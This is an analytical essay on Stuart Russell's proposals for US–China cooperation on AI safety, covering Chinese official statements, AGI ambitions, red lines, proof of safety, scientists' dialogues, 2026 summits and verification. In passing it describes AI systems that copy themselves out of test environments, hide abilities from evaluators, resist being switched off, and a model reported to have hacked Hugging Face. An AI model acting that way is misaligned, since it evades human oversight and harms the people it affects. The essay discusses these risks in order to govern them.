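The strongest evidence that official thinking has moved towards Russell's is an article published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), written under the name Qing Yuan, states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

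Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who also collected more sceptical reactions. Some readers thought the article expressed the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The surrounding sentence supports the more alarming reading, since a mere burst of progress would not usually come with a warning about human survival.

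The passage is brief, though, and comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then recommends red lines, early-warning systems and emergency plans, but also room for industry to experiment. He suggests countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. He attacks unnamed countries for export controls and for exaggerating national security concerns, and he never asks for slower development.

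On 27 November the journal's website repeated the survival warning word for word in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the editors evidently stand by it. But the repetition is not independent evidence of what the leadership plans to do, and the article came out three days before Xi met Trump, when Beijing had diplomatic reasons to sound responsible. A Central Committee document with the same warning, or a law based on it, would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

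There is good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists share Russell's concern about AI, as he claims. Officials have also repeatedly acknowledged the danger, but it is unclear how much this influences their decisions when safety would slow China down. Sheehan judged in 2024 that the leadership was at least as worried about falling further behind America as about the danger, and cited a saying popular among policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

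### Is China aiming for AGI?

Spreading AI through the economy is central to China's published plans. In June 2026 the Party journal Hongqi Wengao carried an essay by Yang Jianlei as part of *The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?* Yang quotes the current five-year plan's call to expand "AI+", the national programme for bringing AI into every industry. He argues that AI is a tool of production and not a new kind of mind, and that China's advantage lies in its millions of manufacturers, which give developers somewhere to test and improve their products. An editor's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the political economist Di Dongsheng, contrasts this approach with a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States.

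Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the race narrative is mainly an American construction. How the narrative spread in Washington fits his thesis, and so does the way Chinese companies distribute their models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all published the weights (learned numerical values) of leading models, so anyone can download and run them. This makes sense for a company that is behind and wants to win customers, but it would be an odd way to seek a decisive strategic advantage.

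But the same Chinese sources show a desire to lead. Yang calls the move from "following" to "leading" a key problem that China must solve. Chen Zhimin's People's Daily article *Three Paths for China to Lead Global AI Governance* (2026) lists faster breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology among the plans for the next five years, alongside wider use of AI. The language of racing may have taken hold first in Washington, but Zhou also writes of a "model race" in which the gap between China and America keeps narrowing.

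China's AI companies are more openly ambitious than its government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who reports both remarks, thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception. In 2024 Zhipu's chief executive signed a scientists' statement on red lines for AI, so one company can combine public support for limits with an ambition to automate AI research.

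The evidence supports Russell's claim about diffusion as a description of the government's stated priorities. He told Bartlett that China does not consider "putting all your eggs in the AGI basket" the right strategy, and that also seems correct. But this does not mean that nobody in China is trying to build AGI, or that the government would stop a company that came close. Spreading AI through the economy is also compatible with developing better models, because revenue from customers funds the next model and their problems show developers what to improve.

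### Capacity and intention

China has much less computing power for a race than America. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't mean that China has 7% of America's total computing power.

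Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets companies make up some of the difference. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China called American accusations of AI theft "groundless". A US official quoted by Reuters said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

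If the accusation is true, Chinese companies badly want models as good as America's. That doesn't mean that they, let alone their government, want to reach AGI first. A company might distil a rival's model just to sell a cheaper one. Distillation also works best for catching up, since it needs a stronger model to learn from.

A shortage of chips doesn't prove peaceful intentions either. China may favour diffusion because its leaders think it the better strategy, or because they currently lack the chips to race to AGI. Yang's essay gives some support to the second explanation, since he admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. He hopes that foreign restrictions will push China away from the Western habit of piling up computing power and towards an approach that suits its own strengths. Russell's account of Chinese priorities would be more reassuring if China had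 already kept to them when it had all the chips it wanted.

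## What cooperation does he want, and could it work?

Russell wants governments to agree on limits for AI. In his interview with The Trajectory, he suggested that countries start with principles they all accept and then turn to harder matters. He also wants governments to set and enforce red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that are banned outright. His more ambitious proposals are that developers prove AGI is safe before they build it, and that engineers design chips that check whether software is safe to run.

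The US and China could easily agree on the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Xi already says so, and it is hard to imagine an American president disagreeing. Diplomats need some common language before they can negotiate harder commitments, but agreeing on a principle doesn't require any company to change what it is doing.

### Red lines and penalties

In September 2023, at the CogX technology festival in London, Russell gave examples of red lines. He said governments should ban "unallowable behaviors" such as an AI system copying itself or hacking into someone else's computer (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). If a system did either, regulators would take it off the market immediately and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue. Russell wanted violations to threaten the company's survival so that its engineers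 would design systems that stay within the lines.

A ban on self-copying applies however an AI system works, so it largely avoids two objections raised at the same festival. The NATO official David van Weel warned that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete in two years, and the entrepreneur Roeland Decorte said regulators would never have the expertise to know what is in an individual algorithm.

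The penalties are less convincing. Regulators can't recall a model once anyone can download it, and several leading Chinese companies publish their models that way. Taking a product off the market also doesn't affect a model that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face in 2026 crossed one of Russell's red lines, but a government that believes it is in a race has a strong reason not to cripple its leading company over an incident like this.

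### Proof of safety

Russell wants proof in advance because penalties are useless if the first serious violation is also the last. In a December 2025 interview with Whitworth, he compared AGI to an aeroplane. Passengers board because they know a system ensures that the plane works. With AGI, the whole world would be boarding an untested plane that never lands. "We can't get on that aeroplane unless we are absolutely sure", he said, that everyone has done their job.

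Testing alone could not provide that assurance. Russell's limit is one failure in 100 million years. By a standard statistical rule, a developer would have to run a system for about 300 million years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The developer would therefore have to show from the design that people keep control.

Russell's own research aims to design AI systems that are "happy to be turned off". A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist the off switch. A machine that is unsure what people want can treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, which gives it a reason to let them turn it off. Russell admits that this approach is slow and difficult and that the industry isn't pursuing it. But he is more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who see no way to make AI both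 superintelligent and safe. If they are right, his demand for proof of safety amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

In October 2025 Russell signed a statement, organised by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. Whitworth puts the number of signatories at 800. They included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign, although Altman and Amodei had signed a 2023 letter that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Russell again blamed pressure from investors.

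Scientific consensus is a weaker requirement than proof, since experts can agree and be wrong. The public support condition addresses another of Russell's complaints, that companies are risking human extinction "without asking us". But the signatories didn't name anyone to judge whether either condition had been met, and public support would be especially hard to measure in China, where people can't freely criticise government policy.

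Someone would also have to stop a developer who skipped the proof. Russell told Whitworth that his best bet was chips that can check software, though he expects them to be a challenge. Computer scientists have one technique for this, called proof-carrying code. A program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the chip could be fairly simple. Deciding what the proof should establish is much harder. Engineers can state precisely what it means for a program never to read another program's memory, but nobody has yet stated precisely what it means for a language model never to seek power.

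### The scientists' dialogues

Russell has also worked on getting scientists to agree before their governments do. With Yoshua Bengio and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, he convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The participants issued a joint statement after each of the first four meetings:

| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
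|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | A third of AI research budgets for safety, registration of powerful models, independent audits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers about these abilities |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
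| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that countries can verify, research on AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing list includes both of Russell's examples from CogX, though it forbids cyberattacks only if they do serious damage. Its signatories include Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the chief executive of Zhipu. Zhipu now wants a "fully self-training" model, which it could build without breaking the list's rule on self-improvement if a person approved it first.

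The statements are good evidence that Americans aren't alone in fearing a loss of control, and that people from both countries can agree on fairly specific wording. But they are poor evidence about governments, because the organisers choose whom to invite, signatories give up nothing by signing, and none of them can commit a state. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, regards some distance from government as useful. Its *International AI Safety Dialogues* recommends less negotiation than official summits tend to involve, and organisers who favour neither the US nor China. Scientists can more easily admit doubts when they aren't bargaining for their country, though someone will eventually have to do that bargaining.

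### What the two governments did in 2026

The two governments held no official AI talks for two years after May 2024, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found remarkable given the pace of development (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Trump said afterwards that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and when a reporter asked what kind, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

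Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific and wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Terrorists with a powerful model are a different danger from a model that nobody controls, and a government can guard against terrorists without slowing its own AI development.

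Xi's visit to Washington in September led both governments to announce a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. This dialogue covers AI in general. Its name reflects Trump's wish for the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

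Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to slow AI development. On the day of their summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) also reports that both men rebuffed calls from the American tech industry for slower development.

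The United States and China took a similar position on slowing down AI but differed more over international rules. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) covers the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could keep talking and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so on regulation the United States still looked like "the odd one out", as Russell had called it.

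The two accounts diverged further after Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", an agreement Xinhua does not mention.

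In the most concrete account, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch a major operation by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. If Beijing confirms Bessent's account, the agreement would be the nearest thing the two countries have to a new red line, though it restricts how armies use AI, not what companies build. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department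 had again restricted China's access to advanced chips.

There is no evidence that Russell or IDAIS caused any of this. The incident channel resembles the emergency arrangements that scientists requested in Venice, but Bessent said he was worried about non-state actors and cyberattacks.

### Could each side check on the other?

A pact that limited AI development would need verification, since each country would suspect the other of cheating. Large data centres are the easiest thing to monitor because they use enormous amounts of power, and outsiders such as Epoch AI already estimate their capacity. But knowing a data centre's capacity isn't enough to tell whether a company is using the chips to serve customers or to train a new model. Training methods also keep improving, so a limit on computing power that rules out dangerous models this year may not do so next year. And AI models are harder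 to track than missiles because they can be copied onto a hard drive.

Russell's chips with built-in safety checks would help only if both countries used them. Bessent said that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own. The more American export controls push China towards Huawei, the less of China's AI a safety check in Nvidia's chips would cover. Beijing is also wary of American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in another of the company's chips, so engineers from both countries would have to be able to inspect the design. Human inspectors could learn more by examining training records and testing models, but Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models and would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into the laboratories that made them.

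Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example and catastrophe worth 0, a country that puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 10% expects 70 if both sides hold back, 90 if it secretly races alone and 54 if both race. If the rival detects cheating with probability d and responds by racing too, cheating is worth 90 − 36d, which is less than 70 once d is above about 56%. Catching a little more than half of all cheating would therefore be enough, provided inspectors catch it while the rival can still respond. A country that fears catastrophe more would have less reason to cheat.

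Mutual suspicion could still prevent a deal. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated issues. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media accuse the United States of conflating AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade", while Washington is unsure what China wants. Both sides have some reason for suspicion. Beijing would see an American proposal to cap computing power as the chip controls under another name, and a cap could freeze America's lead. Washington can see Chinese appeals for human control as an attempt to slow America down, especially when China's binding rules leave its own laboratories free to build what they like. Red lines on behaviour are easier to defend as fair than caps on computing power, because a ban on AI that copies itself applies equally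 no matter who is ahead.

Events so far in 2026 support the University of Technology Sydney article's view that the two countries can make AI safer but can't slow it down. An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent's cyberattack for an act of war, and neither government had to give up anything to set it up. This would not be enough for Russell. The channel helps with accidents that people can recover from, but it doesn't give researchers more time to solve the control problem.

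### A pact without trust

Countries can cooperate without trusting each other. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has kept up unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security even when US–China relations were bad. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to the two countries' shared interest in avoiding unintended escalation. Xiao also thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

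A stronger pact could rest on the same interest. The two governments would agree now on warning signs, such as a model that copies itself out of a test environment or hides its abilities from evaluators. They would also agree on a response if a sign appeared, perhaps a halt by both to all training above a certain size. Each would share its test results and let the other repeat the tests. Each would need to see whether the other had stopped, and could resume training if it hadn't, so neither would have to trust the other's intentions. Such a pact would also avoid the dispute over how dangerous AI is today, because a government that thinks the danger remote gives up little by promising to react to evidence it doesn't expect to see.

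A government can't credibly promise to halt AI training if it lacks the power to halt it at home, and for now neither the US nor China has that power. Bessent said in May that everything American AI companies were doing with the government on safety was voluntary, and China's rules on generative AI exempt models that companies don't offer to the Chinese public. Either country could give itself the power to halt training without waiting for the other, and it would lose nothing in the meantime if it used that power only after a warning sign.

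However, the warning signs might come too late. A dangerous system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until people could no longer stop it. Both governments would also have to restrain their companies just when those companies seemed closest to something extremely valuable. Russell's demand for proof in advance does not rely on a timely warning, but governments would have to stop before they had seen anything go badly wrong.
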